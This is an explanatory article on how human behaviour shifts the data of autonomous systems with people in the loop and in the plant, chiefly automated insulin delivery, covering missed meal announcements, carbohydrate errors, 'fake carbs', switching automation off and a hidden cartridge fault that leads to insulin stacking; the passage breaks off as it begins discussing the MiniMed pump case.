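# Autonomous systems with people in the loop and in the plant: how human behaviour shifts their data, and how to warn in time

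## What does it mean for a person to be in the loop or in the plant?

An autonomous system measures something about the world, works out a response and acts, without waiting for a person to order each step. Examples include cars that hold their lane, autopilots, refinery control systems and insulin pumps that set their own doses. Hardly any of them run without people. A driver watches the road and may grab the wheel; someone wearing a pump eats lunch and may or may not enter the meal into it. Engineers train and test such systems on data that reflect some assumed pattern of human behaviour. Once a system is in daily use, people adapt to it, which changes the data. Researchers study how this change comes about, when it becomes dangerous, and whether a warning can reach someone early enough to help. Most of their vocabulary comes from control engineering.

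A *controller* is whatever chooses the next action, and the *plant* is the physical process on which it acts. The plant need not be a machine. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018), a work on building controllers automatically from a specification, opens with insulin delivery: the patient's body is the plant and the infusion device is the controller. A *sensor* measures the state of the plant and an *actuator* changes it. *Feedback* means that the measured result of one action goes into the choice of the next. Anything else that pushes on the plant, such as a gust of wind or a sandwich, is a *disturbance*. In symbols, the standard model is

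dX/dt = f(X) + g(X)·π(X)

where X is the state of the plant, f describes how that state evolves when nobody intervenes, g describes how strongly an input acts, and π is the controller's rule for turning a state into an input. Engineers call a model of this form *control-affine*, because the input enters it linearly. The equation has no term for a person.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

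People who write about automation disagree on what "in the loop" means. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, go by who approves the action. With a human *in* the loop, the system does nothing until a person approves, which suits slow, separate decisions such as planning a trajectory. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts independently while the person supervises, receiving status updates and giving guidance. With the human *out* of the loop, the machine acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions, for instance where regular communication is impossible. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) goes by physical control instead, so that "in the loop" means constant, uninterrupted control of the system and "on the loop" means the ability to override it. Somebody who approves a spacecraft's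 trajectory once an hour is in the loop on the first definition but not on the second.

*Operational Safety in Human-in-the-loop Human-in-the-plant Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee, Maity and colleagues, 2024) uses a third definition, which is broader than the other two. The person in the loop starts and stops the automation and gives it manual inputs when something looks unsafe or inefficient, so the term includes a supervisor who mostly watches. This is the useful sense for studying how people change a system's data, because even a rare override or new setting alters the record.

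A person can be in the loop without making decisions. *Human-in-the-loop model predictive control of an irrigation canal* (van Overloop, Maestre and colleagues, 2015) describes a canal where the controller makes all the decisions and the operators act as sensors and actuators, taking the measurements and carrying out the control actions.

### How people got into the plant

In older control engineering, the person was in the loop but outside the plant. *Man-Machine Control Systems*, a tutorial chapter for a book due out in 1969, covers driving, flying and running an industrial process. In each case, the person gives inputs to a group of devices that make up the plant and gets information back. The lecture slides of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II* show the same arrangement, with a pilot controlling an airplane (marked as the plant) and a sensor and a display closing the loop. The slides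 call modelling the human "notoriously problematic" outside manual tracking tasks.

*Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control*, by Munir, Stankovic and colleagues, sets out the main obstacles to feedback control with people involved, the first being the lack of a full account of the types of such systems. Samad (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Control*, later sorted them into four templates: human-in-the-plant, human-in-the-controller, human-machine symbiosis and humans-in-control-loops. In a later chapter, *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems*, Samad (2023) keeps the first three and calls the fourth humans-in-multiagent-loops.

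The idea behind the first template predates 2020. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) uses a classification from an earlier work that includes a class for humans as "the objects of control", with home comfort systems and social media among the examples. It also points out that people have two roles in natural resource management, since the system regulates their consumption and they help decide on the regulation. Banerjee and colleagues' term "human-in-the-loop human-in-the-plant" names this double role and applies it to a single individual.

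*When does a control system compute?* (2026) gives an everyday example. A driver who adjusts the car's air temperature until it feels right is both the controller and the thing under control. If the driver adjusts it for a passenger who complains of the cold, the driver is the controller and the passenger is the thing under control.

### How automated insulin delivery works

In type 1 diabetes the immune system has destroyed the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood. About 8.4 million people have the condition, according to *GlucOS* (2024), a paper on securing insulin systems. Without automation the patient is the control system, according to the textbook module *Blood Glucose Control in Diabetic Patients*. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too little insulin leaves glucose high, while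 too much drives it below 70, which is called hypoglycaemia. Kushner, Bequette and colleagues (2019) warn in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems* that incorrect insulin delivery can end in coma or death.

Automated insulin delivery (AID), which many papers call the artificial pancreas, takes over part of the job. Every five minutes, a sensor under the skin reports glucose in the tissue fluid, and a control algorithm in the pump or on a phone forecasts where glucose is heading. The algorithm then computes how much insulin should keep the forecast within limits, and the pump delivers a small dose, called a *micro-bolus*. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) gives a forecast horizon of 30 minutes. In the system that supplied the paper's data, the algorithm compares possible doses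 by their predicted effect and penalises glucose above a zone of 90–120 mg/dL by day and 100–120 mg/dL by night.

Food raises glucose faster than insulin from under the skin can lower it, so a controller that waits for the rise is already late. Most systems therefore rely on the user to announce a meal and estimate its carbohydrate. Control engineers call this *feedforward*: acting on a disturbance before its effect shows. Banerjee, Maity and colleagues (2024), in *CPS-LLM*, a paper on planning insulin use with language models, give the usual formula:

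meal bolus = carbohydrate (g) ÷ carb ratio − insulin on board

The carb ratio must be the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. (The paper's text gives it as units per gram, but then the division would not give a dose.) Someone about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, with a ratio of 10 and 2 units of insulin still active, would take 6 − 2 = 4 units. If glucose is already high, the user can add a *correction bolus*, which is the gap between the reading and the target divided by a personal correction factor. At 200 mg/dL, with a target of 120 mg/dL and a factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, the correction is 2 units. The system that Ngabonziza and colleagues describe allows at most 2 units of correction on top of a meal bolus, and only when glucose is above 150 mg/dL.

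The awkward term is *insulin on board*, the insulin already given that has not finished acting. No sensor in the system measures it. In the model that *CPS-LLM* uses, a dose u reaches an internal state y through two delays:

d²y/dt² + 2k₁·dy/dt + k₁²·y = k₁²·u

For a single dose at time zero, the solution is proportional to t·e^(−k₁t). It starts at zero, peaks at time 1/k₁ and declines slowly. The value of k₁ varies from person to person. Common bolus calculators replace this curve with a straight line that falls to zero over an "insulin action time" chosen by the user. Banerjee and colleagues call the result a gross estimate that is often inaccurate. The delay also matters for behaviour, because a person who checks the screen half an hour after a dose sees a glucose level that most of the dose has not yet affected.

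### One person, two places

The AID user is in the loop because the user announces meals, injects extra insulin and changes settings. In the Loop system, for example, *CPS-LLM* describes users raising the glucose target from 90 to 110 mg/dL at mealtimes and putting it back two hours later. The same user is in the plant because the process under control is the chemistry of the user's own blood. Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta (2025), in *Synthesizing Operationally Safe Controllers*, put it as the human mind in the loop and the human body in the plant. The equation now needs more terms:

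dX/dt = f_ω(X) + g_ω(X)·(π(X, s) + u_ex)

A person's decisions enter the system through the settings s and the external input u_ex, such as a bolus that the user orders by hand. The coefficients ω describe how that person's body absorbs, responds to and clears insulin.

Banerjee and colleagues describe a three-way interaction between the person, the body and the controller. The person affects the body directly by eating or taking insulin, and the body returns biological feedback, such as the shakiness that can come with low glucose. The controller connects to the body through the sensor and the pump. The person adjusts the controller's settings and sees its graphs on a screen. A rise in glucose therefore reaches the person and the controller by separate routes. Both may respond without fully knowing what the other is about to do, and the body receives the sum of their doses. Some users also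 give the controller false information, entering carbohydrate they are not going to eat to get more insulin out of the pump.

In other kinds of automation, different people usually hold these positions. A driver supervising an automated car is in the loop in the wide sense. Hobbs and Li would say the driver is *on* the loop, as would *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, which reports that California requires on-the-loop control for automated vehicles. A person is in the plant only if their body or behaviour is part of the process that the controller regulates. The driver is therefore not in the plant, despite sitting in the car and being at risk of injury in a crash.

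A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car has no access to its controls, but the car has to regulate the gap between them. That gap also depends on the pedestrian, who may speed up, stop or step back in response to the car. This is a reason to put the pedestrian in the plant. The classification is open to dispute, and *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* lists pedestrian management under multi-agent systems instead. Both classifications allow for the pedestrian's response to the car, which is what matters for the data.

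During a single flight, an airline pilot can be the controller when flying by hand and a supervisor when the autopilot is engaged. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) used simulation to test two ways of handling a severe fault. The pilot either takes over or leaves the autopilot flying and gives it two parameter estimates, much as an AID user changes a setting. The roles are reversed on F-16 fighters, where the pilot flies while an automatic ground-collision system monitors the flight and pulls the aircraft up when a crash is imminent. Hobbs and Li credit this system with saving 13 pilots.

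### Operational data and distribution shift

*Operational data* are the sensor readings, user inputs and control actions that a system records in real use. Banerjee and colleagues worked with such data from 20 people who each used Tandem's Control-IQ, a commercial automated insulin delivery (AID) system, for 22 weeks. Each person averaged 522 meals with a bolus and 261 correction boluses without a meal. Per day, this is about five manual doses, compared with 288 glucose readings.

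*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which engineers built or tested a system and the data it receives in use. Let P(x) be how often each input x occurs, and P(y|x) how likely each outcome y is given that input. In an *input shift* (also called covariate shift), P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, a user who takes a night job now eats at three in the morning. If the body handles a given meal and dose as before, the only change is that a rare situation has become common. In a *relation shift* (concept shift, or concept drift), P(y|x) itself changes. Participants in the Control-IQ study took hydrocortisone, a steroid, on two supervised days. Steroids blunt the effect of insulin, so the same reading and dose lead to a higher glucose level than they did the day before. In the equation, an input shift moves X, s or u_ex to values that were rare in the tests, while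 a relation shift changes ω. Engineers can correct for an input shift by collecting more data at those values, but a relation shift makes some of the old data misleading.

Whether a change appears as a shift in the inputs or a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes depends partly on what the system records. If a user eats a snack without announcing it, their body responds as usual, but in the system's data glucose rises after readings that used to precede a flat line, which looks like a change in the relation. Differences between people raise the same difficulty. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a hazard analysis of insulin dosing by machine learning, notes that clinical trials often exclude people with other illnesses and people from minority groups, so the resulting doses suit patients who resemble the participants. If the system's inputs include a patient's other illnesses,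 the wider population is an input shift. Otherwise, the same readings now lead to different outcomes. The problem also occurs in factories. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, cite a study of 43 workers wearing fatigue sensors, in which models trained on one demographic group did markedly worse on others.

Safety certification before release deals with shift mainly by trying to anticipate it. The developer states a requirement, such as that glucose G(t) stays between 70 and 200 mg/dL at all times, then looks for violations through experiments and model-based verification. Experiments test a set of representative scenarios, but Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that they are expensive to run and that choosing the scenarios is partly a matter of judgement. Model-based verification covers more cases. Software computes the *reach set*, an approximate envelope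 of everything the modelled system could do from a whole range of starting conditions, and checks it against the requirement. The reach set can't be computed exactly for most realistic systems, so some cases stay uncertain, and designers try to make those cases improbable. Hobbs and Li note that civil aviation limits the rate of catastrophic avionics faults to around one in a billion. If the system includes a person, certification also needs some way to represent that person. Banerjee and colleagues report that existing methods use an "average user", whose meals and extra doses enter the calculation as random noise with a known probability distribution.

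## Which human actions change the data the system sees?

An AID system has no sensor for food. It records what the user enters, while the user's glucose responds to what the user eats. Let c be the carbohydrate in a meal and ĉ the amount entered, both in grams, and let R be the carb ratio. The meal bolus then misses the correct dose by

(ĉ − c) ÷ R

units of insulin. If the user forgets to announce the meal, ĉ is missing and the algorithm doses as if it were zero. A bad guess makes ĉ false by accident, and some users make it false on purpose. Other actions leave every entry correct but change how the body responds to food and insulin, or take glucose to levels that were rare in testing. Users also switch the automation off, which leaves a gap in the record of how it performs.

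### Meals that nobody announces

*Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses* (Coutant, Bismuth and colleagues, 2023) followed 60 French children aged 6 to 12. The children moved from a pump with a glucose sensor but no automatic dosing to Control-IQ, at first only in the evening and at night, later around the clock. An unannounced meal leaves no entry, so the researchers had to infer it from the glucose trace. They counted a missed bolus when a child took none during one of four mealtime windows and glucose rose within an hour to above 200 mg/dL or by more than 100 mg/dL. Two observers independently read the data for each of 6,817 days. In 20 children who had named days on which they missed a bolus, the method found every case. The method may still overlook small snacks. The researchers expect about 10 g of carbohydrate to raise a child's glucose by 55 mg/dL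 in half an hour, which will often fall short of both thresholds.

Before automatic dosing, 12% of days had at least one missed bolus. The share rose to 15% when automatic dosing was used in the evening and at night, 16% after the first 18 weeks of round-the-clock use, and 22% at week 72. The share of days with two or more missed boluses rose from 2% to 6%. Individual children missed at least one bolus on anywhere from 1% to 84% of days. The afternoon snack accounted for 42% of missed boluses.

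The usual measure of the consequences is *time in range*, the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Without automatic dosing, it was 54% on days with no missed bolus, 49.5% on days with one and 45% on days with two or more. With Control-IQ running all day, the figures were about 67%, 64.5% and 62%. One missed bolus therefore lowered time in range by about 4.5 percentage points without automatic dosing and 2.5 with it. The children also forgot more often with Control-IQ, but the smaller effect of forgetting may not be the reason. The study had no group that stayed on manual dosing for the whole period, and the children were more than a year older by the end.

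Data from the start of a trial can misrepresent how people behave later. During the two-week run-in, the children missed almost no boluses, so Coutant and colleagues excluded that period. They took their baseline from a later one, when a software error had forced the trial to suspend automatic dosing for several weeks. A system certified on the run-in data would have been certified for children who almost never miss a bolus.

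*Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* (Buckingham, Christiansen and colleagues, 2018) tested the same lapse under supervision. Twelve adults using an experimental AID system in a hotel ate identical lunches, averaging 48 g of carbohydrate, on two days, once with a bolus and once without. Mean peak glucose was 180 mg/dL with the bolus and 243 mg/dL without it. In the four hours after the meal, the algorithm delivered 3.7 units with the bolus and 6.6 without it, so it made up 2.9 of the 5.2 missing units after glucose had begun to rise. In the data, a missed announcement appears as a steep rise in glucose and a burst of automatic insulin with no recorded meal, a pattern that a missed-meal detector can look for.

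### Wrong estimates

A user who does announce a meal still has to estimate its carbohydrate content. To justify testing their system with wrong boluses, Buckingham and colleagues cite a finding that adults scored 59% on estimating the carbohydrate in foods they often ate. The finding comes from *Accuracy of Carbohydrate Counting in Adults* (Meade and Rushton, 2016), a study of patients taking insulin by repeated injection or by pump. The 59% is an average score on an accuracy test, so it does not mean that estimates were wrong by 41%, and it gives no error in grams from which to calculate a dose. A more useful result from the same study, which Buckingham and colleagues also cite, is that 82% of the adults overestimated, by an average of 40%. For a 60 g meal and a ratio of 10 g per unit, that would be 2.4 units too many.

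Such scores can combine different skills. In *Carbohydrate counting knowledge and its association with diabetes distress*, a study from the United Arab Emirates, patients averaged a similar 60.9% on a 43-point quiz. All of them knew that cooked rice contains carbohydrate, and 97.5% knew that bread does. Only 27.5% knew how much is in a cup of rice, and 25% knew how much is in a cup of pasta, so people like this would announce the meals that contain carbohydrate but enter the wrong amounts.

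*Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations* compared people's own estimates of the carbohydrate in a meal with those of a phone app that analyses pictures of the plate. People's errors averaged 18 g for small meals, 26 g for medium ones and 39 g for large ones. The app's errors averaged 10, 10 and 16 g. At 10 g of carbohydrate per unit of insulin, an error of 39 g changes the dose by almost 4 units. The spread was wider than the average (a standard deviation of 47 g for large meals), so some estimates must have been far worse. Large errors probably happen when people eat large meals. In the 50 patients of *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, lunch and dinner each averaged about 80 g, breakfast 58 g and snacks 37 g.

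The harm depends on the direction of the error. An algorithm can add insulin after an underestimate, but after an overestimate it can only withhold future doses, because it cannot remove insulin already under the skin. Buckingham and colleagues gave 12 adults the same breakfast twice, once with the calculated bolus and once with 130% of it. The larger bolus contained 1.6 extra units, and the algorithm later held back only 0.4. Two people went below 70 mg/dL after the larger bolus and none after the normal one. Three needed extra carbohydrate. The researchers judged the system safe, and the average difference in lowest glucose (114 against 121 mg/dL) could easily be due to chance. However, they tested only a 30% overestimate, on people under constant supervision, and the average overestimate they cite is 40%.

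Precise carbohydrate counting seems to matter less than one might expect. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a trial in which adolescents using the MiniMed 780G, a commercial AID system, either counted carbohydrate or chose among three personalised fixed amounts. Time in range was 80.3% for those who counted and 73.5% for those who chose a fixed amount.

A constant error can even cancel out. Suppose a user always enters 1.4 times the true amount, and a clinician adjusts the carb ratio until glucose after meals looks right. The ratio will settle at 1.4R, and the dose, 1.4c ÷ 1.4R, is correct. A change in the error is then dangerous. If the same user buys an accurate counting app, ĉ falls to c but the ratio stays at 1.4R, so every meal bolus is almost 30% too small. The entries have shifted although the user eats exactly as before.

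### Carbohydrate that nobody eats

Users sometimes enter carbohydrate only to get more insulin, and call these entries *fake carbs* or phantom boluses. Mewes, Wäldchen and colleagues (2022), in *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, interviewed 12 women who used open-source AID, systems that users assemble from published software and existing pumps. Two of the 12 used fake carbs. One of them, aged 46, said she first changes her settings and adds fake carbs if that does not work. The algorithm then counts the fake carbs as food still to be absorbed and doses more aggressively.

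The researchers recruited through social media from a community of unusually engaged users, so two in twelve is not an estimate of how common the practice is. Nefs (2022), in *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes Care*, reviews such compensatory behaviour and traces it to frustration with the system and distrust of it. She suspects that it is more common than people realise, because many users hesitate to tell their clinicians or even other users, but she gives no figure. Pump logs do not show how common it is either, because a fake entry looks the same as a real one when the user makes it, and if glucose later fails to rise, the user may equally have skipped the meal or gone for a run.

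In pregnancy, clinicians themselves suggest entering fake carbs. Resi, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian diabetes associations, recommend fasting glucose between 70 and 95 mg/dL, but the lowest target on the MiniMed 780G insulin pump is 100 mg/dL. Users can strengthen the carb ratio so that the pump gives more insulin per gram. However, according to the protocol *Closed-loop insulin delivery in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes (CRISTAL)*, the pump's "safe meal bolus" function gives less than the calculated bolus when the algorithm predicts a raised risk of hypoglycaemia. Users cannot turn this function off. Resi and colleagues therefore suggest entering 10–70% more carbohydrate than planned for the meal. For a 60 g meal, the system would record 66–102 g.

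Resi and colleagues also list fake carbs at bedtime as an option for Control-IQ and two other commercial systems when fasting glucose stays high. But they warn against relying on fake carbs after meals with Control-IQ and with CamAPS FX, another system for which they prefer manual boluses. All this advice is expert opinion, and they acknowledge that no randomised trial has tested a formal protocol for boosting meal boluses on the 780G. The 780G's manufacturer does not recommend adjusting the carbohydrate entry to get a desired dose, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*.

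There is some indirect evidence on the safety of overstating carbohydrate intake. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* reports that women using the 780G in the CRISTAL trial were advised to enter more carbohydrate than they ate. Under close medical supervision, they spent 2.5% of the time below 63 mg/dL, against 4.1% with standard care. The trial compared whole treatments, however, so it doesn't show what effect the false entries had.

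These entries are deliberate. The pregnant user and her clinician know what dose they want, and the carbohydrate field is the only input that will make the controller deliver it. But ĉ is then a dose request expressed in grams rather than a measurement of food. Anyone who later uses the log to estimate how far a gram of carbohydrate raises her glucose will get c/ĉ times the true value, or two-thirds of it if she enters 90 g for a 60 g meal. The false entries do further damage when a developer retrains a model on them.

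Users sometimes repurpose a field for reasons unrelated to dosing. One of the women whom Mewes and colleagues interviewed used AndroidAPS, an open-source app, and recorded the first day of her period in the field meant for the age of the insulin in the pump, which let her see it next to her glucose curve. Anyone studying how insulin deteriorates with age would have to learn this from her. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) point out in *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* that personal wearable systems typically do not verify where their data come from, on the assumption that wearers have little reason to subvert their own device.

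### Settings and overrides

Nine of the 12 women in the interviews used presets that scale several dosing settings together. One keeps a preset at 80 or 90% of her usual insulin for part of her cycle, then switches to 120% when her glucose starts running high. After such a change, the same glucose reading and meal entry lead to a different dose, though the entries are still true. The system also stores the preset, so an analyst can separate the data from before and after the switch, which is impossible with an unlabelled fake meal.

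This suggests that locking the settings will not necessarily stop users from changing the dose, and may just move the change into a field where it is harder to see. On the 780G, for example, users cannot alter the correction factor in automatic mode. Locked settings do not fully explain the behaviour, though. In the interviews, two women using open-source systems, which let users adjust almost everything, still added fake carbs on top of their presets.

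Changing a car's settings also changes its driving data. Ngabonziza and colleagues mention automatic braking that a person can enable or disable. With it off, the car responds differently to the same obstacle detected at the same distance, so its behaviour would look inconsistent in a log that omits the setting.

### The body changes its response

Exercise, hormones and stress can all alter the effect of a unit of insulin. They change the coefficients ω from the previous section while the user's entries stay correct. Ngabonziza and colleagues describe someone who eats, takes the prescribed bolus and then exercises hard. Exercise raises sensitivity to insulin, so a dose that was right for the meal can now cause dangerous hypoglycaemia. They do not measure the size of the effect. In an invented example, if one unit normally covers 10 g and after exercise covers 15 g, a 60 g meal needs 4 units,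 but the standard formula gives 6. Amorim, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Carbohydrate Counting Accuracy*, tell patients to adjust both the carb ratio and the correction factor for physical activity and illness. For exercise, this requires the patient to know about it before the bolus.

The menstrual cycle changes insulin needs over days, and the direction varies between women. Women whom Mewes and colleagues interviewed reported needing up to 35% more insulin between ovulation and the next period, enough to raise a 6-unit meal bolus to 8.1 units. But one woman cut her insulin to 80% of her usual dose in the same phase. At the start of menstruation, five women reduced their insulin by 10–30% and four increased it by 10–20%.

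These are self-reports from a small group, and laboratory results are mixed. In one study cited by Mewes and colleagues, 16 women received infusions of glucose and insulin under controlled conditions, and some had lower insulin sensitivity after ovulation. Other studies they cite could not confirm this. In a pilot study of four women wearing glucose sensors, the patterns differed between women but repeated over several cycles in the same woman, which may explain part of the disagreement. If this holds more widely, an average over many women could show almost no effect even if each woman has a large, predictable one.

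Most of the women also adjusted their insulin late, because they feared that raising it too soon would cause hypoglycaemia. They waited until glucose had trended upwards for a few days, so their settings lagged behind the change in their bodies. Some exercised to offset the insulin resistance instead of changing the settings.

Pregnancy brings the largest changes. Insulin needs typically double or triple in the second and third trimesters, according to *Use of Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System during Pregnancy*. Resi and colleagues note that these needs drop abruptly after delivery, so settings that were right the day before the birth could then give a severe overdose. Stress is harder to quantify. Nefs reports that daily stressors may make glucose more variable, but the effect varies widely between people and in the same person at different times.

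### Slow adaptation

Changes over months or years are hard to see because no single day looks unusual. In *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes*, Royston, Ware and colleagues (2026) analysed 48 months of data from 48 young people who started automated insulin delivery (AID) at ages 10 to 16, soon after diagnosis. The median number of meal boluses fell from 5.5 to 3.7 a day, and the carbohydrate entered fell from 236 to 184 g a day. Meal boluses supplied 58% of all insulin in the first three months and 34% in the last six. Time in range fell from 81% to 65%.

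Royston and colleagues attribute the pattern to missed boluses and boluses that were too small, with the algorithm making up part of the difference. A rough way to check which mattered more is to divide the medians, which gives about 43 g per bolus at the start and 50 g at the end, so the entries became fewer but not smaller. This fits with users leaving out snacks, which the French children also missed most often. Other explanations remain possible, because the body's own insulin production declines after diagnosis, puberty makes insulin less effective, and the researchers had no record of what the participants ate. Both biological changes can account for the doubling of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, from 0.6 to 1.3 units, but they do not readily explain why growing teenagers would enter less food.

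Once an automated system is running, users may almost stop making manual corrections or continue making them. In the French study, correction boluses outside meals fell to practically zero once Control-IQ was running, while automatic insulin rose from 0.27 to 0.44 units per kilogram a day. But Control-IQ users in Banerjee and colleagues' data still gave themselves about 1.7 such corrections a day. Both groups used the same product, so a model of an "average user" would have described neither.

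Nefs reviews reports of possible causes of such trends. People who rely heavily on the algorithm may forget tasks and become less skilled at counting carbohydrates. Some also eat more snacks, larger portions and more fatty food. These eating changes differ from forgetting because they put the body in states that used to be less common, even if the user announces every snack.

In a partly automated car, the equivalent would be a driver who looks away for a little longer each week, or takes up other tasks at the wheel. Speed and lane position might hardly change, because the automation controls both. The shift would then show only in data about the driver, such as camera recordings of their gaze. One can't estimate how quickly drivers change from how quickly insulin users do, because a forgotten bolus shows on the screen within hours, whereas a driver can look away many times before anything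 happens on the road.

### Automation that people switch off

A log of automated operation covers only the situations in which people left the automation on. It gives P(x | on), the frequency of each situation while the system was running, but a developer wants P(x), the frequency of each situation the user encounters, whether the system is on or off. The two are equal only if people switch the system on and off without regard to the situation.

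Many users switch automatic mode off or never start it. According to Nefs, average use of automatic mode dropped to 50% within six months in some samples, mainly younger ones. Up to a third of users of one first-generation system stopped using it within three to six months, although later products may do better. In one diverse group of adults, 31% of those who had the system never started automatic mode. People with higher HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months, used the algorithm less. The logs therefore over-represent people whose diabetes was already under better control.

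Users' trust also varies with the situation. Nefs reports that they trust the system least around meals and exercise, and that some go back to manual control for a time. If they do so mainly at those moments, which is sensible when the controller handles them badly, the log will lack the data needed to improve the controller there. Other users keep the automation on but limit exercise or carbohydrate to spend more time in range, so their excellent results are due partly to the algorithm and partly to these restrictions.

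Researchers then filter the data further. Royston and colleagues counted only days when the system was in automatic mode at least 50% of the time, and excluded one participant for deliberately restricting carbohydrate. Both choices are reasonable for a study of how the system works when people use it, but they also remove some of the behaviour a safety analyst would want to see.

The same selection can happen in driving. Someone who uses lane-keeping only on clear motorways builds up a long, clean record that contains no rain or country roads. The system's inputs shift the first time they leave it on during a wet evening, and this shift could not have been predicted from the record.

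### Errors and sensible responses

One way to tell an error from a sensible response is to ask whether the user would still do it with a better controller. A pregnant woman would not need to enter fake carbs if her pump allowed a target of 80 mg/dL, and fewer people would switch to manual control for exercise if the algorithm handled it well. People would still miscount the carbs in pasta under most controllers. Missed announcements fall in between, because users forget them but automation has made forgetting less harmful. A sensible response can still be hazardous, because it may produce the right dose but leave a false record for the people or systems that later use the data.

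| Action or change | What changes in the data | Time scale | Error or sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed meal announcement | An input is missing; glucose and automatic insulin rise with no recorded meal | Hours for each meal; more frequent over months | Lapse, at a lower cost under automation |
| Carbohydrate-counting error | An input is false by accident | Each meal; harmful mainly when large or when the usual error changes | Error |
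| Fake carbs | An input is false on purpose; grams stand for a desired dose | Each entry; repeated for months in pregnancy | Sensible where no setting gives the needed dose |
| Override or new setting | The same readings and entries lead to a different dose | Hours to weeks | Usually sensible, often late |
| Exercise | The relation between insulin and glucose moves | Hours | Ordinary life; the dose has to follow |
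| Menstrual cycle | The relation moves, in different directions in different women | Days, repeating each cycle | Bodily change |
| Pregnancy and birth | The relation moves by a factor of two to three, then reverses | Months, then abruptly | Bodily change |
| Stress | The relation becomes more variable | Day to day; size uncertain | Bodily change |
| Gradual reliance on automation | Fewer entries, more automatic insulin, different eating | Months to years | Mixed |
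| Switching automation off, or avoiding hard situations | Some situations are missing or rare in the log | Hours to permanently | Often sensible, but hides weak points |

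## How can a normal human response turn a hidden fault into an accident?

Most actions described so far do little harm while the equipment works. An AID user sees high glucose, gives a correction bolus, and glucose comes down. But the user is responding to a symptom and has to guess the cause. If a hidden fault produces the same symptom, the usual response may be wrong.

Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, classify faults by whether developers tested a particular system for them and whether anyone in the field had seen them. Glucose sensor errors meet both conditions, and AID systems have safeguards against them. An *unknown unknown* meets neither condition, and the paper's example is a cartridge fault in Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an early AID pump, before the first cases came to light. A fault can also be known in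 the field while a particular product lacks protection against it, and the paper puts the Boeing 737 MAX in this group.

### Insulin that arrives late

In the scenario that Maity and colleagues describe, a cartridge fault holds back part of a dose while the pump's log shows a normal delivery. Glucose rises, and the user correctly concludes that the body has not had enough insulin and gives a correction bolus. The held-back insulin then enters the body as well. Clinicians call overlapping doses *insulin stacking* and teach users to avoid it by tracking earlier doses. This user cannot, because the log is wrong about when the earlier dose arrived.

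An invented example shows the arithmetic. Someone at 120 mg/dL, which is also their target, eats 75 g of carbohydrate. Their carb ratio is 10 g per unit, so the pump commands 7.5 units. A blockage holds back 60% of the dose, or 4.5 units, and only 3 units reach the body. When glucose gets to 270 mg/dL, the user works out a correction with a factor of 50 mg/dL per unit:

(270 − 120) ÷ 50 = 3 units

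The correction goes in normally. Then the blockage clears, and the total that acts is

3 + 4.5 + 3 = 10.5 units

The meal needed 7.5 units of insulin. The 3 surplus units lower glucose by 3 × 50 = 150 mg/dL more than intended. One surplus unit would be enough to take this person from 120 to 70 mg/dL, the threshold for hypoglycaemia. To cancel all three, the person would have to eat about 30 g of carbohydrate before glucose falls too low.

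The correction is dangerous because the missing insulin is delayed rather than lost, and neither the glucose curve nor the pump log shows which. If the insulin had leaked away for good, the correction would have been sensible but slightly too small, because the body would have received 6 units for a meal that needed 7.5.

Correcting is also a good habit on the whole. The Control-IQ users in Banerjee and colleagues' data gave themselves roughly 620 corrections a year outside meals. If a delayed dose had led to one of those corrections, the user would still have been right to make the rest.

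A bolus calculator that subtracts insulin on board might prevent the overdose, because it would count all 7.5 units as delivered and could recommend a small correction or none. But the user would then see glucose climbing while the pump recommended little or no insulin. Maity and colleagues expect some users to get around the pump by entering a phantom meal, the fake carbs of the previous section. The automatic controller can make the same mistake as the user. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2024) point out in *Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* that the controller assumes the body has received every dose it ordered. It may therefore respond to the rising glucose by ordering more insulin.

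The evidence for this chain comes from simulation. To test a detector that tracks the coefficients of a model of the body instead of the glucose readings, Maity and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for testing AID controllers. They gave a simulated patient 7.5 units of insulin with a 20 g meal, blocked 20% to 80% of the dose, and released the blocked insulin after 50 to 150 minutes (assuming the paper's unlabelled times are minutes). In some runs, they added a phantom meal.

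The paper's text says that glucose stayed above 70 mg/dL in every run in its tables, but one of its figures shows that a blockage and a phantom meal together broke the safety requirement. The simulations therefore support the claim that the combination can be dangerous, but they don't show how often it would be. The dose was also unusually large for such a small meal.

### What went wrong with the MiniMed pumps

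Maity and colleagues link their scenario to a real product, citing a lawsuit against Medtronic over 1 death and 20,000 injuries. The official account differs on both the cause and the numbers.

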